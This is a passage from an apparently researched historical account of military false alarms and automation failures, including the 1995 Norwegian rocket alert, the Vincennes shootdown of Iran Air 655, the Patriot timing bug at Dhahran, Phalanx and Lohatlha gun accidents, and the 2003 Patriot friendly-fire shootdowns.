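The rocket was larger than any that scientists had previously launched from Andøya. Forden and colleagues explain why it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The radar could not detect the first two stages, which fell away below its horizon. It detected the spent third stage trailing the rocket, much as a Trident's first stage would, and then a nosecone coming off at about the height and speed expected of a Trident. The rocket's path also crossed the route from the American missile fields to Moscow. A warhead exploding there at high altitude could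 have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack, so seeing only one missile was less reassuring than it would have been to Petrov.

On 21 December 1994 Norway's foreign ministry had written to warn neighbouring countries, including Russia, giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window of almost four weeks. The letter did not reach the radar operators. Some accounts blame the Russian foreign ministry for failing to pass it on, while an American senator said it had been lost in the post. The radar had correctly detected a rocket, so the main failure was organisational. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

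The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time. This was the Cheget, a terminal that linked him to his military commanders and could transmit permission to use nuclear weapons. Many Western accounts treat his statement as fact. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, calling the episode "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian defence ministry research institute, saw no danger, "none at all". Podvig rated the danger 3 out of 10.

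Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence. According to Podvig, no disinterested source with knowledge of the system has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. The Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to use the statement to remind the West of Russia's nuclear power while the war in Chechnya was making its army look weak. Accounts of the forces' response also conflict. According to a history by the US European Command, submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation, but Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reportedly did not reach the launch crews at missile bases.

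Russia could also consult its satellites, which were watching the American missile fields that morning and would have shown that no land-based missiles had taken off. They could not rule out an attack from submarines, because Oko did not cover the oceans. This may be why, as Forden and colleagues note, Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Even if Yeltsin opened the briefcase, the procedure Podvig describes would have allowed him to issue only the preliminary command, and there is no account of him issuing it.

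That safeguard may be weaker now. Since 2020 Russia's published nuclear doctrine has listed "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks the old procedure probably survives, but says a real move to launching on warning would make false alarms more dangerous. In December 2025 the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Blog archive* described the satellites that replaced Oko as "not in good shape".

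## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 by USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the climbing airliner accurately since take-off, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. Captain Will Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, whereas officers in the missile alarms of 1979 to 1983 could compare different kinds of sensor or consult other command posts.

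### A crew expecting an attack

American warships were in the Persian Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait to be fired on before shooting. In April 1988 American forces fought Iranian ships there, and Iranian fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by airliners. Shortly before the shootdown, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend.

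On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired towards the *Vincennes*'s helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS *Elmer Montgomery*, went after the boats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. Four minutes later Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes after its scheduled departure. According to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1990), a written argument to the International Court of Justice, the scheduled time was for leaving the gate, and take-off normally followed 10 to 15 minutes later. The plane climbed inside a civil air corridor 20 nautical miles wide, about 3 miles from its centre line.

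### What Aegis measured and what it left to the crew

The radar gave Aegis each aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude. It could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, and operators could not even judge a contact's size. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew had to infer an aircraft's type from its transponder, radar emissions, behaviour and answers to radio calls.

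Rogers and his advisers sat in front of four large screens, on which aircraft appeared as symbols with lines for speed and direction. These screens could not show altitude in real time. To see an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select its track and read the number on a small readout at the console. The readout did not show rate of climb, so the operator had to remember the previous number and compare it with the current one to tell whether the aircraft was rising or falling.

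The ship also had two ways to read a transponder. Aegis sent IFF queries and attached the replies to tracks. An operator could also send queries through a separate unit, the remote control indicator, but the replies were not always attached to a track. Only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Both civilian and military aircraft answer in Mode III, so a Mode III reply could not prove that an aircraft was an airliner.

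### From take-off to launch

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs a timeline from the ship's data tapes and testimony. At 10:17, the radar detected Flight 655 from 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The crew checked an airline schedule but did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War* (2018), Cox, the director of the Navy's historical office, attributes this partly to the dim light in the control room, the different time zones of Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

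At 10:20 the identification supervisor reported a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Another crew member added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screen. In the same minute a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned sharply at 30 knots to aim its other gun, and books and equipment fell off the desks.

A minute later Rogers told his superior in Bahrain, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable data link and could not check the identification. An officer behind Rogers stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

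The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship at 10:22, and Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no emissions from a fighter's radar. He was mostly watching the gunboats. A petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator reported over the internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, and by the end he was shouting. Rogers's air-warfare adviser passed this on to him. Just after 10:24 Rogers gave the order, an operator pressed the button that authorised firing, and Rogers turned a key. Two missiles hit the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

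The Americans had broadcast about ten warnings. Most went out on a military frequency that airliners cannot receive, and the rest could have applied to other aircraft. Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, found that only one was specifically coded for Flight 655, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*. They also found that the *Vincennes* could not listen to the pilot's conversations with air traffic control.

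### The Fogarty inquiry and the missing descent

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, was the policy director of Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gulf. He held hearings from 13 to 19 July. Navy engineers recovered nearly all the data from the ship's tapes and could reconstruct which tracks most operators had selected and what their readouts showed. They could not do this for the consoles of Rogers and his two main advisers. The airliner's flight recorder was not available.

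The tapes show that Flight 655 climbed continuously and sent only a Mode III code, 6760. The table compares its recorded altitude with the altitudes crew members remembered.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitudes recalled by crew members (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 9,000; 10,500 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700; 7,800; 11,000 |
| 12 | 12,370 | 7,800 |
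| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800; 10,000 |

Some of these memories probably date from after the missiles hit. The inquiry traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the track's altitude 33 seconds after the strike, when the aircraft was falling. The same figure appeared in the ship's message that evening, along with a speed of 445 knots. When the tape data leaked, Time pointed out that Crowe's first public account had described a descending aircraft at 7,500 feet, flying at 520 miles an hour.

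This does not explain why the coordinator reported a descent before the launch. Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings closed. They suggested scenario fulfilment, meaning that the coordinator expected an attack once he heard "F-14" and learned that the aircraft was ignoring warnings, and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. He also thought that the officer supervising air defence was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead, and others accepted his reports.

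Scenario fulfilment explains the direction of the error, but the specialists could not test it, and it could explain almost any mistake that made an expected attack seem more real. The inquiry also considered a simpler possibility, that the coordinator had mixed up range and altitude or that listeners had heard his ranges as altitudes. The coordinator reportedly described a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, which supports this explanation because listeners would have understood exactly that rate if they had heard "11, 10, 9" as thousands of feet when the numbers were miles.

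Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had and that no one had been negligent. He judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data.

### A reply from the airfield

The leading explanation for the military code is that it came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the identification supervisor took it for Flight 655's. His remote control indicator accepted replies only from a chosen band of distances, called a range gate, which an operator had to move by hand. When he selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, the gate covered the airfield. He kept the track selected for almost 90 seconds, and the gate stayed in place while the airliner flew towards the ship.

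Normally the ship would have been too far away to receive a signal from the ground, but that morning a layer of air over the sea was bending radio waves along the surface and extending their range, an effect called ducting.

The tapes confirm how long the supervisor had the track selected, and weather data support the ducting. But Aegis attached no Mode II reply to the airliner's track, so the only evidence for the code is the memories of a few operators, some of whom also misremembered the Mode III code. An Iranian C-130 transport that took off as the ship fired its missiles was sending code 11 in Mode I, another military mode. Investigators thought someone might have confused this with code 1100 in Mode II. A parked aircraft could plausibly have sent a Mode II reply, but nobody has identified the aircraft.

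### A track number that changed hands

Rogers later offered another explanation for the reports of a descent. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, set it out in detail. American and allied ships shared tracks over a data link, and each ship had its own block of track numbers. The *Vincennes* first gave Flight 655 the number 4474. The frigate USS *Sides* entered the same aircraft as 4131, a number outside its block. Aegis matched both numbers to one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse without alerting the crew.

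The destroyer USS *Spruance* then gave the track number 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman, and data from a British ship brought that track into the *Vincennes*'s system. According to Rogers, when the airliner was about 20 miles away he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" Someone typed the old number into a keypad and answered that the aircraft was descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots, which was true of the A-6.

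The tapes provide some support for this explanation. At 10:22 an operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, and the readout showed an aircraft 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 or 450 knots, although its recorded speed never exceeded 385. The A-6 could also have created the impression of a descent, because a person who heard 12,000 feet for the A-6 and then read 10,000 for the airliner would think that one aircraft had descended.

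Other evidence fits less well. The two men who remembered the high speed paired it with 7,800 feet, not with the A-6's altitude. Track 4474 left the system 40 seconds after the operator selected it, about when, by Crowe's estimate, the coordinator began to report a descent. Dotterway also divided the crew's recollections into those close to the recorded altitude and those far from it, found that the altitudes rose over time in the first group and fell in the second, and concluded that there were two aircraft. But most of the inaccurate recollections were low altitudes from the last two minutes, so that group would show a fall whatever had caused the errors.

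The inquiry ruled out a "track crossover" because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not settle Rogers's explanation, which concerns 4474. Cox presents the 4474 mix-up as fact. It probably contributed to the confusion at 20 miles, but it explains the shouting that followed less well.

### What the *Sides* concluded

The *Sides* was about 18 miles from the *Vincennes* and received much of the same information over the data link. Its captain, David Carlson, did not question reports that the aircraft was an F-14, but he judged it no threat because it was climbing, fairly slow and emitting no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. He aimed his missile-guidance radar at it, which usually made Iranian military aircraft turn back, but it flew on.

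Cox writes that Carlson took the aircraft for an airliner, but Carlson says in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* that he learned it was one only after the shooting. Some of his crew had recognised the transponder code as a regular pilgrim flight's. They told the inquiry that they had reported this to the officer directing the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it.

When Carlson heard that Rogers intended to fire, he said nothing because he assumed that the crew of an Aegis cruiser must have information he lacked. He later accepted some of the responsibility. Carlson's experience on the *Sides* shows that people could judge the aircraft correctly from similar data, even with the wrong label on it. But his task was easier, because the aircraft was heading for the *Vincennes* and would not pass close to the *Sides*, and he was not in a gunfight.

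### The captain's conduct and the ship's position

Carlson thought that Rogers had created the emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported Carlson's claim that the cruiser was already nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" for its aggressive behaviour. According to the U.S. Naval Institute study, Rogers had been running towards the gunboats at top speed for half an hour. He had permission to fire at 10:11, but according to Crowe's 1992 testimony to Congress, the boats did not turn towards him until 10:12.

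By then the *Vincennes* was inside Iran's territorial waters, having crossed the 12-mile limit at about 10:10. Crowe had told reporters in 1988 that it was in international waters, and the public version of Fogarty's report omitted the crossing. In December 1988, ICAO's report placed the ship in Iranian waters, using navigation data from American naval officers. Crowe conceded in 1992 that the Aegis tapes showed the crossing, but argued that the ship had a right to be there. Rogers continued to deny that it had entered Iranian waters. Cox, writing for the Navy, accepts that the ship entered them against standing orders, and says that Less did not know this when he allowed Rogers to engage the boats.

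The ship's position undermines the official account, in which the captain had no control over his circumstances, because a slower approach, or none, would have given the crew more time and fewer distractions. It does not explain why anyone misjudged the airliner's altitude.

### Iran's claim that the act was deliberate

Iran told the court that the crew had not misidentified the airliner. The consoles displayed its altitude, speed and civilian code in plain figures, and Iran found it "inconceivable" that trained operators had misread them. The ship had the airline schedule, and Flight 655 was the only airliner due to leave Bandar Abbas across the Gulf early that morning. The crew had also correctly identified an Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft, which Iran took as proof that Aegis could distinguish types of aircraft. Iran also noted that the Americans had made hundreds of deletions in the public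 report.

The deletions are a fair reason for suspicion, but the rest of the argument depends on the decision-makers having looked at the figures. Rogers did not normally use his own readout, and his adviser testified that he had trusted the men reporting to him. The crew had been following the P-3 on a routine patrol, so they did not need radar to identify it. Rogers also announced over the radio that he was about to fire on an F-14, let it pass the 20-mile line while the ships kept warning it, and then reported shooting down an F-14. These actions are consistent with a belief that the aircraft was an F-14. Cox writes that Iranians still believe the act was deliberate.

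### A correct machine or a badly designed one

General George Crist, the head of Central Command, mostly blamed the air-warfare adviser, whose console showed the aircraft's altitude rising. A quick look at it would have exposed the mistake. Crowe was more forgiving and wrote that no commander can check every report during a fight.

Fogarty found no fault in Aegis, but he recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a range gate that followed the selected track. Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and thought the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. None of these recommendations dealt with the silent reuse of track numbers.

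Both lessons are partly right, because they apply to different errors. If the technical explanations are correct, the readings of the military code and the A-6's descent were accurate, but the crew attributed them to the wrong aircraft, a mistake the equipment made easy. The coordinator's final reports are harder to blame on design, since his own readout showed the correct altitude.

Better displays would have saved the airliner only if the false reports affected the decision to fire. Crowe doubted that they did. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy approaching the ship and ignoring warnings. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The timing of that report is uncertain. The coordinator remembered reporting the descent at 11 miles, possibly 10, and 9, but the recorded data put the aircraft about 11.5 miles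 away when Rogers gave the order. Crowe placed the first such report 20 to 30 seconds earlier. Rogers's behaviour gives Crist's view some support. At 20 miles he already believed he faced an F-14 ignoring his warnings, and he waited. Before he fired, he heard that it was diving, but it had also come almost 9 miles closer.

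## Software and gun failures in air defence, 1989 to 2007

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at the missile because its software searched the wrong part of the sky. In the *Vincennes* incident, by contrast, the system had tracked the aircraft accurately and the crew misjudged it.

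### A tenth of a second in binary

Patriot's designers expected it to fight Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles an hour, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), it faced missiles flying at about 3,750 miles an hour, and most batteries stayed in fixed positions. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

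When the radar first detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be when the radar next looked. It then processed only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate confirmed the detection, and tracking continued. If the gate was empty, the battery had no target to engage.

The computer made the prediction by multiplying the missile's speed by the time since the last detection. It counted time in tenths of a second from when it was switched on and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

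A binary computer builds fractions from halves, quarters, eighths and so on. One tenth becomes the endless sum 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 + ..., just as a third never ends in decimals. Patriot's registers held only 24 bits, so the stored value of one tenth was too small by about 0.000000095. The converted time therefore fell behind by that many seconds with each tick of the clock. After 100 hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, it was about 0.34 seconds behind.

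A missile flying at 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, covers about 575 metres in that time. UPC's *The Patriot Missile Failure*, a university teaching page, uses this speed and gets "more than half a kilometer". GAO's own table gives 687 metres because it uses a higher speed than GAO's text. Dividing each distance in the table by its clock error gives about 2,000 metres a second.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 1,676 metres a second |
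|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

GAO does not explain the higher speed. It may be higher because Iraq fired a lengthened Scud with a lighter warhead. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, write that this version re-entered the atmosphere considerably faster than the original.

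The outcome is the same whichever speed is used. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which would take about 20 hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so after 100 hours it was about five times that limit.

### A correction in only some places

The clock error should have been harmless. Skeel (1992) pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer was switched on. If both pulse times are too small by almost the same amount, the error nearly cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other.

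If the radar sends two pulses one second apart after running for 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the computer's crude conversion puts them at 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds. The calculated interval between them is wrong by only about a millionth of a second, in which time a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

Skeel, a computer scientist, made further inquiries and learned that programmers adapting Patriot to fast missiles had added a subroutine that converted the time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer could then subtract a crude time from an accurate one. In the example, it would subtract 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and get 1.3433 seconds. It would overestimate the missile's flight time by a third of a second and put the gate too far along its path.

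Skeel does not name his source for this, but it explains why the clock error did not cancel, which GAO's account of the error does not. It also means that using the accurate subroutine in only some places made tracking worse than using the crude conversion everywhere would have.

An earlier explanation put more weight on the missile's speed. According to an Aviation Week article summarised in *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), this Scud flew faster than expected and exceeded limits in the software, so the system never displayed it to the crew. GAO's explanation is better supported because GAO staff checked the Army's findings against the program itself. In both accounts, the crew had no target to engage.

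### The warning from Israel

Patriot had no built-in data recorder. Portable ones were available, but American commanders did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours.

The office confirmed the problem, wrote a correction and released it on 16 February in a new version of the software. But officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. They never calculated how long a battery could run before it became useless. They could have done this by simple proportion, since a gate that shifts by 20 per cent in eight hours shifts by 50 per cent in 20 hours.

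On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that new software was coming. The message did not specify a number of hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a restart every few hours would have prevented the failure. GAO's account of the message mentions no instruction to restart. The battery at Dhahran probably began its last continuous run around the time the message went out, a little over 100 hours before the Scud arrived.

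The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime transport. Installing the software would also have taken the battery out of service for at least an hour or two.

The programmers made the original mistake, but the Army had two weeks in which it could have compensated for it by issuing a specific instruction. The crew was unlikely to discover the error on its own because a drifting range gate did not look like a fault.

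With a working clock, the battery could have fired at the Scud that hit the barracks, but it might well have missed. The Army at first said Patriot had succeeded against 96 per cent of the Scuds it engaged, then lowered the figure to 69 and finally 59 per cent. Moshe Arens, Israel's defence minister during the war, later said Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. Sullivan and colleagues found that news videos contradicted the Army's scores and that the main technical objections to the videos were weak. Iraq's missiles also tended to break up as they fell, leaving the warhead in a stream of debris.

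Patriot failed in the opposite way in Iraq in 2003, when it classified a British aircraft as an incoming missile (The Register, *Patriot missile*).

### How a close-in gun fires by itself

A warship's close-in gun is its last defence against an incoming missile. The American Phalanx combines a 20 mm cannon, two radars and a computer in one mount. One radar searches for approaching objects. The computer works out their speed and course, ignores those that are too slow or will miss the ship, and selects the most urgent. The other radar tracks that object precisely so the computer can aim the gun. During a burst, this radar also tracks the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim to bring them closer to the target.

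*Shielding U.S. Warships* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) placed this last layer of defence about one mile from the ship. A missile flying at 605 knots covers a mile in about five seconds. Phalanx could fire within two seconds of detecting a target, at nearly 3,000 rounds a minute, according to *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996). If the crew had to approve each target, they would use up much of the time available.

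The crew can instead keep the gun in standby, in which it does not fire, and switch to automatic when they expect an attack, but they may switch too late. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the *Stark*'s Phalanx was in standby when the Iraqi missiles hit in 1987.

An air-defence gun in automatic mode endangers anything friendly that moves like a missile or lies beyond its target. The early Phalanx had no camera to show the crew what it was aiming at, and its bullets could hit a ship miles away.

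### Accidents at sea, 1989 to 1996

On 11 October 1989 the cargo ship USS *El Paso* and the assault ship USS *Iwo Jima* were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from the *El Paso*'s Phalanx gun killed the *Iwo Jima*'s navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor. According to a widely repeated account, the gun had already hit a target drone and fired at it again as it fell, with the *Iwo Jima* behind it. This is plausible because falling wreckage can still be moving towards the firing ship. But in the week of the accident the Navy had not yet identified the objects that struck the two men, and the drone explanation comes from later retellings. If that explanation is right, the gun operated according to its rules, and the exercise's organisers had left another ship in its line of fire.

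The next accident happened in combat on 25 February 1991, the same day as the Dhahran strike. Before dawn, Iraq fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of allied ships off Kuwait. One crashed into the sea. The other flew towards the battleship USS *Missouri*, which launched chaff, a cloud of small reflectors that looks like a target to a missile's radar. According to Wikiwand's *USS Jarrett*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode and locked on to the *Missouri*'s chaff. Four of its bullets hit the battleship, two to three miles away, but injured nobody.

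The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the *Jarrett* did not fire at the missile, which was out of range. This is consistent with the gun having fired at chaff, but it is harder to understand why a gun designed to target fast, approaching objects would fire at a drifting cloud. The *Missouri*'s four Phalanxes, which the crew had also switched to automatic, did not fire. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*, the decoys confused the missile, which passed close behind the *Missouri* before the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot it down.

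On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun, which hit the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the *Yugiri* rescued them within minutes.

Japanese officials first suspected a mechanical fault and said the gun's programming should have prevented it from hitting the aircraft. Four months later, a Japanese inquiry blamed human error. It found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996). The inquiry also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

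The officer's margin for error depends on the length of the tow cable, about which the two governments disagreed. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* cites American officials who put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft and a Japanese official who said the cable was only 100 metres long. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would have been about 25 seconds behind it by the American figure and about half a second behind by the Japanese one. A careful officer could have timed the order safely with a gap of 25 seconds, but nobody could have done so with half a second, and the planners would then deserve most of the blame. The American figure is more believable, since a pilot would be unlikely to agree to tow a target for live fire 100 metres behind him.

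The manufacturer later added infrared and television cameras to Phalanx, mainly to help it hit surface targets. The cameras also let the crew see what the gun is aiming at.

### The "robot cannon" at Lohatlha, 2007

The deadliest of these gun accidents happened on 12 October 2007 at an army training centre at Lohatlha in South Africa. A twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round and fired along the row of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

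In the first press account, *9 killed in army horror*, Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007) wrote that the gun had jammed and then spun through 360 degrees, firing hundreds of shells until its magazines were empty. They wrote that an officer tried to shut it down but could not because "the computer gremlin had taken over". The story soon spread abroad. Boing Boing (2007) quoted a Wired blog's remark that such weapons occasionally "start firing mysteriously on their own", and Time wrote of "robotic cannons" that could acquire targets and reload themselves.

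The defence minister, Lekota, gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, facing targets on the ground. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others went on firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung completely to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second. On this account, the failure was that the gun turned, and it may not have started firing by itself, because its crew had already resumed firing.

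Lekota also said that all the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in place. A gun in this mode does not choose targets. In the other mode, which he called electric, the gun can move within boundaries set in a computer.

The official figures are not consistent. Lekota said the burst lasted an eighth of a second, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), while Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. Hosken and colleagues put the gun's rate of fire at 550 rounds a minute. If that was the rate for each barrel, 15 to 20 shots would have taken about two seconds, so Lekota's figure looks too short. Two seconds was still too short for anyone to intervene.

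### A sheared pin or a software fault

The suspicion about software had a more serious basis than the headlines. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence artillery in the 1990s, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but the gun knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that the Swiss manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, and did so without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo.

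Young's evidence shows that these guns could swing dangerously, but it does not show that software was the cause. Jim O'Halloran, a specialist at the defence publisher Jane's, thought a mechanical failure more likely. He suggested in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) that a jammed shell had gone off and ignited other ammunition, and that this spun the turret.

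In January 2008, Semono (2008, *Lekota*) reported that the army's board of inquiry had also found a mechanical cause, but a different one. On gun 124, the connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor control. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. A police investigation also found a mechanical cause, and both inquiries ruled out negligence and software.

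This is the best-supported explanation. It fits a gun in manual mode, and the sheared pins in other guns are physical evidence of a recurring defect. However, the published findings do not explain what force turned the gun after the part broke. The broken lever may have left the motor connected after the crew had selected hand control. Without the whole report, outsiders could not easily check how the board had ruled out software. A ministry spokesman had said that the whole report was unlikely to be released, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008).

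Young did not accept that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut its electrical and hydraulic power if it starts to. He thought they should be standard on a firing range. If he was right that they were missing, their absence is a stronger criticism than his suspicion about the software, because end-stops would have protected the other crews whether a pin or the software had failed. The board recommended redesigning the guns to make them safer to handle and testing them again before the army accepted them back into service.

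The software explanation has persisted since the inquiry. Oyewole, Isike and colleagues (2025) open *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* with the Lohatlha accident, writing that people believed a software error caused it, although there were also signs of a mechanical failure. They cite reports from 2007, before the board announced its findings. They argue that the accident shows the danger of automated weapons "regardless of the cause", but a pin broke in a gun that soldiers had aimed by hand, so the accident is poor evidence about what happens when a computer aims the gun.

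## Patriot missiles against friendly aircraft in Iraq, 2003

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The shootdowns are much better evidence about automated weapons than the Lohatlha accident, because in both cases Patriot's software had reported an enemy missile before anyone fired.

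The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted up to 62 Patriot units in the war, 40 of them American. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Tornado was descending towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado instantly.

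The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), explains why Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The system identified such missiles partly by their flight path and partly by the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. In the inquiry's view, the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

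The battery queried the aircraft in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and got no answer. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the flight, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The airmen therefore had no reason to follow the procedures for returning without IFF.

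Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the fault had left Mode 1 working, and a power failure might have disabled both modes.

The battery had trouble getting the codes because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no data link to show it the wider air picture. McCarthy (2013) points out in the MIT thesis *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that this left the crew with only Mode 4 to identify the aircraft.

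The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, gives less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. The difference matters because the inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

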